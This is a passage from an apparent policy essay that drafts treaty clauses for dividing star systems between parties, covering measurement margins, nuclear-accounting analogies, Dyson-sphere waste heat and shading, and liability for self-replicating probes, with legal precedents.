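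The enforcer needs a margin above the limit, and how large it must be depends on the number of tests. With one test a year in each of 100 billion systems, a false-alarm rate of one in a billion still produces 100 false accusations a year. If only ten parties a year exceed their limits, and the enforcer catches all of them, ten out of eleven accusations will be false.

A wider margin reduces false alarms but misses more violations. The table shows this trade-off when errors are normally distributed and every party emits exactly its limit, which is the worst case for false alarms.

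| Margin above the limit, in standard deviations | Chance of a false alarm per test | False alarms a year in 100 billion systems | Excess the enforcer would catch 95% of the time, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5% | 5 billion | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 130 million | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 100 | 7.6 |
| 7.4 | 1 in 15 trillion | Fewer than 0.01 | 9.0 |

The enforcer can make false alarms much rarer with a surprisingly small loss of sensitivity. From the top row to the bottom, false alarms fall by a factor of nearly a trillion, while the smallest excess that the enforcer reliably catches not quite triples. In the example, A would probably get away with 45 units but not with 50.

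Real instruments make large errors more often than a bell curve predicts. A cracked sensor or a software bug can produce a wildly wrong reading, and if that happens in one test in a million, there will be 100,000 false alarms a year even with a wide margin. The enforcer should therefore require agreement between instruments of different design. If two instruments each fail in one test in ten million, and their faults are unrelated, both will fail in only one test in 100 trillion. Repeating a measurement also helps with random errors, but not with bad calibration, which produces the same error every time.

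The margin has a drawback for B, since every party can exceed its quota slightly without much danger of being caught. The division can allow for this by setting quotas low enough that the total stays within the guaranteed level even if everyone uses the whole margin. The ITU describes a similar reserve in radio engineering, where engineers have long made the wanted signal stronger than it needs to be to allow for interference.

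### What plutonium accounting can teach

The inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) face the same trade-off on Earth. They have to determine whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons, and one of their main tools is bookkeeping. For each accounting period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

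If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero, but in a real plant it almost never is, because scales are imprecise and material sticks to the inside of pipes. The inspectors compare the discrepancy with its expected error and investigate if the discrepancy is too large by comparison. They typically accept a false-alarm rate of about 5%, which is manageable when there are few plants and an alarm leads only to questions.

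The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. A loss that small can be impossible to detect in a large plant. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the typical error is 80 kilograms. For the IAEA to catch a diversion 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the diversion would have to be 3.3 times that error, or about 264 kilograms, which is enough for 33 bombs.

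A large discrepancy can also be innocent. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant had accumulated a plutonium shortfall of about 200 kilograms over a quarter of a century. Officials attributed most of it to plutonium in the waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates. An enforcer that treated every shortfall as proof of theft would have punished Japan for poor measurements.

The IAEA compensates by balancing the accounts more often and by using seals, cameras and inspections. Enforcers would need such methods even more. Suppose A takes apart a planet as massive as the Earth and accounts for the material to one part in a million. The unexplained remainder could be six billion billion kilograms, and a one-kilogram craft is enough for an attack. Accounting is good enough for the shared gas in Clause 2, where only large amounts matter, but to find a small spacecraft the enforcer has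 to watch launch sites and routes out of the system.

The IAEA's practice also suggests different standards of proof for different responses. A weak signal can justify another measurement, while the use of force requires near certainty. For vacuum decay, weak evidence should be enough to pause an experiment, because waiting for certainty could be fatal and a mistaken pause would only delay A. A should therefore have to show in advance that its experiment stays within the range of conditions that have already occurred in nature.

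The following clause is new, although its parts have precedents in radio regulation, tort theory and nuclear inspection. Its numbers are examples for the parties to negotiate. Living organisms will need separate limits because they can multiply after they arrive.

> **Clause 5 (limits, risk and proof).**
>
> (a) *Objects.* The limit is zero without consent. The chance that a party's activities will accidentally put an object into any one other holding may not exceed one in a million per century. To find a violation, the enforcer must detect the object with two instruments of different design and trace it to the party.
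>
> (b) *Diffuse effects.* The limits are the allowances in Clause 4, which apply at the most exposed point of the holding. The division shall state them in absolute physical units, as both a peak and a long-term average. The chance of an accident that reaches m times a limit may not exceed one in 1,000m per century. To find a violation, the enforcer must measure an excess greater than the margin in (d).
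>
> (c) *Runaway physical reactions.* This paragraph covers vacuum decay and any other reaction that could spread through matter or space on its own. Together, the parties may produce energies and densities that could start such a reaction no more often than natural events produce them, and each party may use only its share of that total. Going further requires the consent of every party the reaction could reach. A party must show in advance that it will comply. Until it does, the enforcer may halt the activity on reasonable suspicion.
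>
> (d) *Errors.* Except under (c), the enforcer's margins and checks must be strict enough that all enforcers together expect fewer than one false finding per century. On weaker evidence, the enforcer may only measure more closely.
>
> (e) *Risk and harm.* A party that exceeds a risk cap encroaches even if no harm follows, and staying within the cap is no defence if harm does follow. The enforcer shall calculate risks by a method that the division sets out in advance for all parties.

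## Waste heat and blocked starlight

A can switch off its radars, but it can't avoid giving off heat, because nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat. If A takes its planets apart to surround its star with computers, it will have to get rid of the star's entire output, and some of that will reach B. Clauses 3 to 5 treat heat as a diffuse effect, which A may send to B only up to a limit. But A's star was shining on B long before A built anything, and the clauses don't specify how to count that light.

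### The same power in a different form

A Dyson sphere is a swarm of machines that captures much or all of a star's light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described the idea in 1960. As Wright (2020) explains in *Dyson Spheres*, Dyson imagined many objects on separate orbits. A solid shell would feel no net pull from the star inside it, so it could drift into the star.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, makes the point that matters most to B. A sphere that computes or supports life cannot store energy for long, so once it is running steadily it must radiate as much power as it collects:

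L = 4πR²σT⁴

Here L is the star's power output, R the sphere's radius, T its temperature and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Storing the energy could not put off radiating it for long. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) gives the limit for chemical storage as about one electronvolt per atom. At that density, a store of hydrogen with the mass of Jupiter would be full after taking in a Sun-like star's output for 15 years.

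B therefore receives about as much energy from A's system after A builds its sphere as before, but in a different form. Much of a Sun-like star's light is visible, whereas the sphere's heat has a far longer wavelength. A can send more of the heat in one direction than another. The timing can also change. Dyson expected some starlight to flicker through "chinks in the curtain".

*NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) uses a set of accounts that would suit an enforcer. It divides the energy into starlight intercepted (α), energy generated by other means (ε), waste heat (γ) and orderly emissions such as radio signals (ν). In a steady state, these must balance:

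α + ε = γ + ν

A's system can emit more total power than its star produces only if A generates extra energy, for example by fusing hydrogen from its planets, or draws on stored energy. The enforcer can check this without asking what A does with the energy.

### What a warmer sky costs

Even an enormous increase in A's waste heat would hardly affect B's forests, but it might affect any computers B runs in the cold outskirts of its system, far from its wild planets.

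The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum price. Erasing a bit replaces two possible states of a memory with one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the computer has to release at least that much entropy as heat. At temperature T, this takes an energy of

E = kT ln 2

The bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and about a thirtieth of that at 10 K. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might avoid this limit, but Wright points out that such a computer would still have to dispose of the entropy its errors create.

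The minimum energy needed for computing depends on the temperature of the computer's own radiator. Without a refrigerator, the radiator cannot cool below the temperature of the sky around it, and even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as the colder computer saves. If A warms B's sky, that minimum rises for B.

None of these papers asks what a Dyson sphere does to its neighbours, but their formulas are enough to work it out. Consider a black sphere in B's holding with no power source of its own. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, reaches it from every direction and keeps it at 2.725 K. Light from A's star reaches only the side facing A, with a strength of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre if the star is like the Sun. The ratio of the power absorbed from A to the power absorbed from the background is

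(L/4πd²) / 4σT⁴ = (1.93 × 10⁻⁸) / (1.25 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0015

where d is 4.2 light-years. A's star thus adds about 0.15%, and if A encloses the star, its waste heat adds the same 0.15%.

A could release energy a thousand times faster by mining its star and fusing the hydrogen in reactors, and the supply would last about 70 million years. The black sphere would then absorb 2.54 times as much power as it does from the background alone. Temperature rises with the fourth root of power, so the sphere would warm to 3.44 K and erasing a bit would take 26% more energy.

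That figure is too high for most of the Galaxy, where the sky is already warmer. According to *Physical Processes in the Interstellar Medium* (2014), the microwave background makes up only about a fifth of the radiation energy near the Sun. Starlight provides about half, and the glow of warm dust most of the rest. All three together would keep a black sphere at 4.0 K. *Absorption of Very High Energy Gamma Rays in the Milky Way* (2016) gives lower figures for starlight and dust, but describes its dust figure as an underestimate. The table shows the effect of the starting temperature. In the last two rows, B's computers stay warmer than the sky because of the heat they produce.

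| B's surroundings or equipment | Temperature before | After A's thousandfold release | Increase in the cost of erasing a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave background only | 2.73 K | 3.44 K | 26% |
| Sky near the Sun, lower estimate | 3.69 K | 4.06 K | 10% |
| Sky near the Sun, higher estimate | 4.01 K | 4.31 K | 7% |
| Computers running at 5 K | 5.00 K | 5.16 K | 3% |
| Computers running at 12 K | 12.00 K | 12.01 K | 0.1% |

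The first row may still matter, because B could coat its radiators to reflect starlight. Any surface absorbs and emits a given wavelength about equally well, so a radiator can reflect visible light while emitting its own heat at wavelengths near a millimetre. But it cannot reflect heat that arrives at the wavelengths it uses for cooling, so each watt of A's waste heat does more harm the closer A's temperature is to B's.

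A steady Dyson sphere can therefore harm B slightly without sending it any more energy, by turning light that B could reflect into heat that B must absorb. The effect of A's sphere alone is negligible. But if every star's owner turned its starlight into very cold heat, B's reflective coating would become useless, and B's radiators could cool only to about 4 K instead of close to 2.7 K.

### Would anyone compute that cold?

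Garrett argues that mature civilisations that spend most of their energy on computing have good reason to move their computers out to where the temperature is between 28 and 5 K. Around a Sun-like star, that is roughly 100 to 3,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun (1 AU). Cooling there takes no energy, and some superconductors work without refrigeration. Garrett calls the resulting swarms "Slysh haloes", after V. I. Slysh, who proposed in 1985 that astronomers search for cold Dyson spheres.

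The drawback is that colder radiators must be larger. A radiator needs about a thousandth of a square metre to shed one watt at 300 K, but 425 square metres at 12 K. Garrett calculates that a film weighing five grams per square metre could still radiate the entire output of a Sun-like star at 12 K with 40% of Jupiter's mass.

Wright reaches the opposite conclusion, that the best use of material is usually a small, hot sphere. In his formula, the maximum number of erasures per second is

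r = (4/3) · L/(kT ln 2) · (1 − T/T*)

where T* is the star's temperature. The last factor is the largest fraction of the starlight that can do useful work, and the 4/3 comes from the entropy that radiation carries away. Cooling the sphere increases r, but it also requires a much larger sphere, and doubling the mass raises the computing rate by only about 20%. Garrett accepts the calculation but replies that a long-lived civilisation may run short of energy before it runs short of material.

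This reply is persuasive for parties whose shares are fixed for billions of years, because they can reuse a planet's worth of film but can use up a star's energy only once (leaving aside whether they should wait for a colder universe). But Garrett calls the argument "a suggestion rather than a theorem", and a party that wants quick answers would run its computers hotter.

The table suggests that A would have to do something extreme to cause much trouble even for B's cold computers. The greater danger is that many parties add heat at once. If every party in the Galaxy raised its output a thousandfold, the sky would warm to about 21 K, and erasing a bit would take at least five times as much energy as it does at 4 K. The guaranteed level and quotas in Clause 4 address this problem. Suppose the parties agree that their combined extra heat may raise the power a black sphere absorbs by up to 1%.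 At the stellar density used for the observatory, the parties within 1,000 light-years would reach that limit if each exceeded its star's natural output by 6% of the Sun's output. More distant parties would also need a share, so the real quota would be smaller.

### Counting the star's own light

The quota only works if the division separates this extra heat from the star's natural output. Clause 4 exempts natural effects, but once A encloses its star, all of A's emissions come from machines. If the enforcer counted all of them, A would exceed a 6% quota just by using its own star. The better rule lets A send B as much power, in any form, as the star would have delivered if left alone, and counts only the excess.

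The natural amount will change. A's star may one day swell into a red giant, and *Sunscreen* (Lacki 2018) describes such stars reaching luminosities of 1,000 times the Sun's or more. B would then receive that thousandfold increase, though no one had done anything wrong. A might instead mine its star's hydrogen and make it last long after the star would have died. The natural output would by then be close to zero, so A would be in breach for having saved its fuel. The division can avoid this by letting A carry unused power forward, as long as A never uses its savings to exceed the star's output on the day of signing.

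The wavelength of the waste heat causes a more serious conflict. By Garrett's figures, a complete sphere at 10 K would be about 70 million times brighter than its star at a wavelength of 0.85 millimetres, even though the total power is the same. At 300 K it would be about 7,000 times brighter, which could still blind a telescope that B had pointed nearby. If the division lists such telescopes as protected equipment, Clause 3(b) forbids the sphere while the natural allowance permits it.

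A's claim is stronger here, since a holding that includes a star isn't worth much if its owner can't use the star's energy. But B could still observe at some wavelengths. Garrett mentions radiators designed to be dark at particular frequencies, so the division could reserve a few narrow bands for astronomy and leave the rest of the spectrum open. In the reserved bands, A could emit no more than its star did. A would need slightly larger radiators, and B would lose any observation that depended on the other wavelengths.

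### Aiming heat

Everything so far assumes that A's heat spreads evenly. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia–2MASS-selected stars?* (Blain, 2024) suggests that a civilisation hiding from its neighbours could direct its waste heat away from them. A could do the same out of courtesy to B, or aim the heat at B.

Geometry makes waste heat hard to aim, especially when it is cold. Lacki notes that conservation of étendue limits any beam, so mirrors and lenses can make a source look larger but never make its surface look brighter. To send B a thousand times as much power without generating any more, A would have to squeeze its whole output into a cone extending 3.6 degrees on each side of its centre line. Seen from B, the mirror would have to cover a thousand times the area of the source, making it about 32 times as wide. For direct light from a Sun-like star, a mirror with a radius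 of 0.15 AU, well inside Mercury's orbit, would be enough. For heat from a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit, the mirror would have to reach past Neptune, and for one of Garrett's haloes at 12 K its radius would be about 17,000 AU.

A can get around this by beaming the energy away before it turns into heat. A sphere at 1 AU could in principle export 97% of a Sun-like star's power as radio waves or laser light, by Wright's formula for work that leaves the system. Clause 5(b) already covers such beams because it limits what reaches the most exposed point of B's holding, whether A calls it waste, a signal or a weapon.

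Aiming the exhaust away from B points it at other parties. A cone 3.6 degrees from centre to edge covers a thousandth of the sky and contains about 10,000 of the ten million stars within 1,000 light-years. Blain suggests pointing the exhaust out of the plane of the Galaxy, where there are fewer stars, but A's enforcer would still have to check the quota of every party in the beam.

The exhaust also pushes on the star. Blain calculates that if a Sun-like star's entire output went in one direction, the star would gain about 20 kilometres per second in a billion years. If no other forces acted on it, that push could carry A's star the 4.2 light-years to B in about 11 million years. Sending the exhaust out in two opposite beams would cancel the push.

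A party that didn't cancel it would expose a drafting error. Clause 2 allows for zones that overlap through natural drift, but this movement wouldn't be natural. Clause 3(a) defines an object as a device or a solid or liquid body, and a star is none of these. If A steered its star into B's zone, the clause would apply to the machines around the star but not to the star.

### When A takes the light away

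B may instead complain about losing A's starlight. An Earth-sized planet in B's system collects about 2.5 megawatts from A's star. After A builds its sphere, the planet still receives 2.5 megawatts, but as waste heat, which can do less work because A has already used some of the energy's capacity to do work. If the heat arrives at 12 K and the sky is at 4 K, an ideal engine could turn only two thirds of it into work.

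The light is trivial as a source of power, because it is about 70 billion times weaker than sunlight on Earth. But B would lose one of the brightest stars in its night sky, and some animals on its wild planets might navigate by that star. If A built a complete shell at 5 K, B would see a dark, starless disc more than five times as wide as the full Moon.

Two American courts disagreed about whether a building may block a neighbour's sunlight. In *Fontainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* (1959), a Miami Beach hotel was adding a 14-storey tower that would shade the pool and sunbathing areas of the hotel next door on winter afternoons. A trial judge halted the work on the principle that nobody may use property to injure another. Florida's District Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the principle protects only a neighbour's legal rights, and the court could find no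 American case that recognised a right to light across someone else's land without a contract or statute. It held that a useful building was lawful even if its owner had put it up partly out of spite.

Glenn Prah's house in Wisconsin had solar collectors on the roof, and Richard Maretti began building a house next door that would shade them. In *Prah v. Maretti*, Abrahamson (1982) held for the state's supreme court that blocking sunlight could be a nuisance if it was unreasonable. She traced the older rule against such claims to three policies she considered obsolete: protecting owners' freedom to build, treating sunlight as a mere amenity that lamps could replace, and encouraging rapid development. The court sent the case back without deciding whether Prah should win, because it knew too little about his losses, the suitability of solar heating in that neighbourhood and what it would cost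 Maretti to avoid the harm.

An enforcer can't use this test because it requires comparing the usefulness of A's sphere with the value of B's starlight, which Clause 1 forbids. The Wisconsin Statutes now contain a simpler rule, under which anything built or grown after a neighbour installs a solar energy system is a nuisance if it interferes with the system. Between stars, that rule would let B put up one cheap panel facing A and stop A from ever enclosing its star. Clause 4(d) already rules out creating rights in this way.

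The Florida rule suits A's own star much better. The light begins in A's holding, and B only ever had the use of what escaped. The rule is harsh because A could enclose its star purely to darken B's sky, and the enforcer would have no authority to ask why. But B can buy a promise from A not to block the light, just as American landowners can buy a right to light.

Light that crosses common space is different, because A has no better claim to it than B. Suppose a third party, C, holds another star near B. A could place a screen between B and C's star, outside everyone's zone, and permanently shade B's inner planets from that star. A film as wide as the Earth's orbit would be enough, and at Garrett's density it would weigh about 40% as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. Lacki's earlier paper, *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), describes something far larger, a "blackbox"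 of cold, artificial dust that would capture the starlight of a whole galaxy.

Clause 3 doesn't clearly forbid either project. Nothing enters B's holding, and the clause covers damage done "through" radiation, which is an odd way to describe taking radiation away. William Callow raised the same objection in his dissent in *Prah*, arguing that nuisances such as smoke and noise invade a neighbour's land but a shadow does not. He also thought the legislature, rather than a court, should decide who has a right to sunlight, and the Florida judges said much the same about zoning. The division is the parties' legislation, so they can follow this advice by agreeing in advance that nobody may noticeably shade another holding from common space. The limit can be strict, since A has plenty of room to build in its own holding.

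The following clause corrects the earlier ones. Its rules on natural output, shade and steered stars are new.

> **Clause 6 (heat and light).** This clause prevails over Clauses 2 to 5 where they conflict. (a) *Natural output.* A party may send to another holding, at any wavelength, as much power as its star would have delivered there if left alone. The enforcer shall calculate this amount using the division's model of the star. A party may save unused power for later, but may not use its savings to exceed the star's output on signing day. (b) *Excess power.* All power above that amount counts towards the party's quota, whether it arrives as waste heat, reflected light or a beam. The enforcer shall measure it as the power a standard black sphere would absorb at the holding's most exposed point. (c) *Reserved bands.* The division may reserve narrow bands of wavelengths for listed equipment.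 Within them, a party may emit no more than its star would have emitted. (d) *Shade.* A party may block any light inside its own zone, including all the light of its own star. Outside its zone, it may not reduce the light that reaches another holding by more than the division allows. A party that uses another's starlight gains no right to keep receiving it, but may buy that right. (e) *Steered stars.* If a party changes a star's course, the star's drift is no longer natural, and the star counts as an object under Clause 3(a).

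## Self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe uses local material to build copies of itself, so it can do more harm every year after it reaches B's holding, with no further help from A. Waste heat weakens on its way from A to B, and most of it stops when A stops using energy. Clause 3(a) already forbids A from putting an object into B's holding without consent, but the drafters still have to decide how early an enforcer may act against an object that multiplies, and who is responsible for the copies.

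### How one probe fills a galaxy

The mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) describes how this would work in space. A probe flies to a star, mines a moon or asteroid and builds several copies, which leave for other stars. Almost any small solid body will do, so probes could multiply in systems that settlers would find useless. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates that probes could fill the Galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, and notes that they could carry on after the society that launched them died out.

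Sending self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach would take only about six hours of the Sun's energy output, according to *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone calls the paper the seminal work on the subject.

Self-replicating probes make encroachment hard to define, because one small probe can multiply until its copies occupy B's whole system. By then A may be extinct, and the machines doing the damage may be a thousand generations removed from the one A launched and have a different design.

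### Building, launch, entry or first copy

The violation could occur at any of four moments. The table assumes a probe that travels at 90% of the speed of light and starts copying itself as soon as it reaches B's star.

| Moment | Who can act | Time left before copying starts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A builds the probe | A's enforcer | More than 4.67 years | Ordinary mining machines may look the same |
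| A launches it | A's enforcer, or B's once the light arrives | 4.67 years for A's enforcer, about 170 days for B's | Most launches are harmless |
| It enters B's zone | B's enforcer | About 41 days after the light reaches the star | A small, cold craft is hard to see |
| It makes a copy from B's matter | B's enforcer | None | The occupation has begun |

A ban on building self-replicating probes would forbid too much. Kowald expects them to develop gradually out of mining equipment, as machines that dig up ore gain the ability to refine it and make their own spare parts. A would want such machines to take apart its own planets, which Clause 1 leaves it free to do.

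Counting encroachment only from a probe's first copy has the opposite fault. A could hide a dormant probe on every large comet in B's system and commit no violation for a million years, until all the probes started copying themselves at once.

The delay in communication makes waiting even more dangerous. Suppose a one-tonne probe lands on a comet at the edge of B's system and the number of probes doubles every month. After a year there are about 4,000. News of the landing takes 4.2 years to reach A, and by then the probes have doubled 50 times, to about 10¹⁵, with a combined mass about a thousandth that of Ceres. After six years they would contain about as much matter as the Earth. Growth would slow in practice, because the copies would have to travel farther for material, but B would already have lost a great deal.

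Monthly doubling is only an assumption. Kowald, in line with an earlier estimate by Robert Freitas, assumes that a probe needs 500 years to copy itself. At that rate, B's enforcer could question A and receive an answer 59 times before the probe finished its first copy. But the drafters can't count on slow probes, since a party that wanted to seize territory would build the fastest ones it could.

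The timing shows that Clause 5(a) is wrong to require the enforcer to trace an object to a party before finding a violation. If the records of the probe's origin are in A's system, B's enforcer would have to wait 8.4 years for them, long enough for the probes to double 100 times. B's enforcer should be free to disable any self-replicating machine that enters B's zone without consent, and find out later who sent it.

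It is therefore best to count entry as the violation, whether the probe is dormant or active. But B's enforcer might miss a one-kilogram craft among a trillion comets, so probes should also be checked when they leave A's system.

### A licence to leave

Forethought's rule that every departing probe must carry a nightwatchman provides such a check. It also solves most of the timing problem, because the nightwatchman can stop the probe from replicating where it has no right to, even if the nearest witness is light-years away.

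This would also burden innocent travellers. Forethought accepts that departures might have to wait until people have reflected sufficiently on the nightwatchman's rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits. Even after that, a one-gram camera sent past an empty star might have no room for a superintelligence that could control a whole colony. Every traveller, including those leaving because they object to inspections, would have to submit to one.

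An exemption for craft that can't copy themselves would remove much of this burden. Inspection would then only have to establish whether the craft and its cargo could physically produce a working copy from rock, gas and starlight. All cargo bound for the same place should count together, or A could send a factory in two halves. The answer may change as factories shrink, so the nightwatchmen would need to share updates about replication, just as Forethought wants them to share news of newly discovered dangers.

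The enforcer should have no discretion over who may leave, because it could use that power to imprison a population. It should have to grant a licence by a deadline if the traveller meets a fixed list of conditions. One condition should cover the copy of the enforcer that travels on every probe, since that copy is also a self-replicating machine and can suffer from the same copying errors.

### Could a settled system defend itself?

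The case for licences is stronger if a settled system could not fight off the probes. Stone is certain that self-replicating machines are possible and puts the chance at 75% that they would end a galactic civilisation if someone released them. Stone's essay includes a scenario from the novelist Charlie Stross, who points out that somebody would only have to launch one such probe, once, for it to copy itself, build powerful lasers and fire on any planet that shows signs of technology.

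Lukas Finnveden replied that this scenario involves killing civilisations before they become technologically advanced. An advanced civilisation could probably watch for weapons the probes were building and destroy them before they became a serious threat. Like Millidge, Finnveden thinks defence probably has the advantage in space, but isn't very confident. Another commenter on Stone's essay argued that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be virtually impossible to wipe out unless current physics is badly wrong.

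Stone cannot imagine a defence against a probe that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to overcome them, and expects that attackers will always find a more powerful weapon. Stone admits that this is a minority view among the people consulted, and that one rogue release might not matter much if star systems can defend themselves.

Finnveden's argument is stronger when a system is already settled and monitored. A newly landed probe needs time, material and energy to redesign itself, and a defender with the output of a whole star has far more of all three. Stone's fears are more plausible if the probes have already taken over several unguarded stars and can use those stars' resources to attack.

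B is less secure than Finnveden's argument suggests, because it keeps wild planets and may have few machines. Like a primitive civilisation, it may be unable to shoot down probes, so it depends on its enforcer to watch for them. This may be feasible, since the economist Robin Hanson, whom Stone quotes, worries that predators could map and track all of the roughly hundred billion comets around the Sun, and if they could, an enforcer could too.

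The division needs a rule about probes even if Finnveden is right. Probes that consumed one of B's moons before B's enforcer destroyed them would have encroached, even though they would not have ended any civilisation.

### Copies that stop matching the original

Kowald thinks that most probes would wear out before they got very far. Machines make slightly faulty parts, and those parts go into the machines that build the next generation. In Kowald's simple model, a probe's condition after n generations is S(n), and the time it needs to copy itself is T(n):

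S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here q is the fraction of its condition that each generation passes on, S_d is the condition below which copying fails, and k sets the overall speed. If each generation is 5% worse than the last and copying fails at 10% of the original condition, the line dies out after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart, the probes therefore never get beyond 225 light-years. Travelling at 1% of light speed, they take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and 114,000 years to cover the next 100.

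More careful manufacturing would prevent the decline, but Kowald argues that nobody would bother. Extra checks slow the probe down, and makers who live for a few thousand years at most have little interest in stars that the probes will reach much later. This argument is weak for parties that expect to hold their stars for billions of years. Even if it holds, B is not protected, since B is only one generation away from A.

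Wiley is more optimistic about quality control and cites the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that each new probe could run a checksum, a number calculated from its whole blueprint, and fail to start if the number was wrong. Wiley also compares the about 100 billion copies needed to fill the Galaxy with the about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a human lifetime, which often produce no cancer.

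That comparison assumes one copy per star. The 50 doublings in B's system would produce 10,000 times as many copies as Wiley estimates for the Galaxy. A checksum also wouldn't detect the faults Kowald describes, because worn tools can ruin a probe without changing its blueprint.

Some changes may make probes more dangerous. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider a mutation that makes some probes use other probes as raw material. With some terms combined and relabelled, their equations are:

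dx/dt = (α − m)x − βxy

dy/dt = gy + δxy + mx

There are x original probes and y mutated ones. The originals copy themselves at rate α and mutate at rate m. The mutants' net growth from mining ordinary matter is g. β measures how fast the mutants destroy originals, and δ measures how much they gain by doing so.

An earlier model left out g, so the mutants declined whenever the originals became scarce, and both populations rose and fell in cycles. Chen and colleagues include g because a mutated probe could still mine asteroids, which lets the mutants keep multiplying. Once y exceeds (α − m)/β, the mutants destroy the originals faster than the originals can replace themselves, and then spread about as fast as the originals would have. A clause that covered only the design A launched might soon apply to no surviving machines, so A's responsibility has to extend to all descendants of its probes,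 including mutants.

Chen and colleagues also advise against a kill code, a program that disables any probe that differs too much from its ancestors. The code would link a probe's ability to recognise its relatives with its ability to gather material, so a single fault might affect both. This could produce mutants that feed only on the original probes, which would end the exponential growth. Chen and colleagues consider this a design failure because they want the probes to spread, but B would welcome it. The reasoning is speculative, but it suggests that an enforcer shouldn't accept a kill code as proof that a probe is safe.

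Wiley's other safeguard is the probes' intelligence. An advanced probe should be at least as clever as a human and able to recognise dangerous offspring, so Wiley would dismiss any disaster that we can't imagine happening to a group of wise human explorers. But human explorers have often occupied other people's land, and intelligent probes could decide to do the same. A probe's descendants might even become a civilisation in their own right, and it would then be odd to hold A responsible for them forever, much as parents don't answer for the crimes of their grown children.

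### Escaped water and windblown canola

English law has an old rule about dangerous things that escape, which comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*. A mill owner had a reservoir built above disused mine workings, and the water ran through them and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Mr Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, and Lord Cranworth said the owner was responsible "however careful he may have been".

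This is the right starting point for probes, and Clause 5(e) already treats other accidents this way. A shouldn't escape responsibility by proving that its quality control was excellent.

But the English rule has limits that the division shouldn't copy. Blackburn suggested that an act of God might excuse the owner. A cosmic ray that altered a probe's memory might count as one, which would excuse A for one of the most foreseeable accidents. The rule also covers only "non-natural" uses of land, and an enforcer has no neutral way to decide what the natural use of a star is. According to a textbook from Oxford University Press, some lawyers see little practical significance in the rule today because other parts of the law have expanded to cover the same cases, but A and B have no other law to rely on.

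Unlike water spilled from a reservoir, probes can also multiply after their release, so removing A's probes could take more resources than A owns. A might also no longer exist to supply them. Its star would probably still be there, though, and the enforcers could use its energy and matter for the repairs.

An Australian case about seeds, which can multiply as probes do, ended differently. In 2010 Michael Baxter cut his genetically modified canola and left it out to dry, and strong winds carried about 245 bundles onto Steve and Susan Marsh's organic farm. According to Mondaq, 70% of the Marshes' land lost its organic certification. They sued for $85,000 and a permanent injunction. Australian Food News' *Landmark GM judgment points finger at organic certifying body* reports that a judge dismissed their claims in 2014.

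Lederman and Mainland (2015), in *Organic farmer loses WA Court appeal against GMO crop neighbour*, report that the Marshes lost again on appeal, by two to one. The majority held that the Marshes' decision to farm organically put no additional duty on Baxter. Bunn and Douglas, in *Breaking new ground?*, find the original ruling not entirely satisfying and note its narrow view of when people can recover purely financial losses.

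The majority's reasoning on certification matches Clause 4(d), under which B cannot gain extra protection by adopting a more sensitive use. But the Marshes also stressed in their *Plaintiff's Outline of Closing Submissions* that the bundles carried thousands of viable seeds. Clause 3(a) would make the seeds' arrival a violation whether or not the farm was certified. An enforcer can distinguish viable seeds from dead straw without considering the value of an organic label.

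### One chance in ten thousand

A canola seed is large enough to count as an object under Clause 3(a), but a microbe would count only as fine dust, even if it could multiply on B's planets.

Space agencies already have a numerical rule for microbes. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, publishes a voluntary policy on keeping spacecraft from contaminating other worlds. The current version, COSPAR (2026), sets a general limit of one in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating a planetary body. The limit is stricter for icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa, where the chance of introducing a living Earth organism into an environment warm enough for it to multiply must be below one in 10,000 over 1,000 years.

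Much of this policy would suit an enforcer. It uses physical measurements to define where Earth microbes might replicate: a temperature above −28°C and a minimum availability of water. For icy worlds, the new version uses temperature instead of liquid water as the trigger, because some brines stay liquid below −40°C but can't support life. Dormant organisms count as living. A mission to an icy world must also take precautions unless its planners can show that the precautions are unnecessary. For Mars, the policy limits the risk with a number that engineers can check, allowing a lander to carry at most 500,000 bacterial spores.

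American Scientist's *Infecting Other Worlds* (2001) traces the figure of one in 10,000 to calculations by Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman in the early 1960s, which started from an arbitrary target. When a committee recommended the same figure for Europa in 2000, it cited the old standard, but several members said the number was really a compromise between their personal judgments. *A Historic Choice of Number*, by Sherwood, Ponce and Waltemathe, traces the figure instead to how well hospitals could sterilise equipment in the 1940s. The parties to a division could still adopt it, but it has no special authority.

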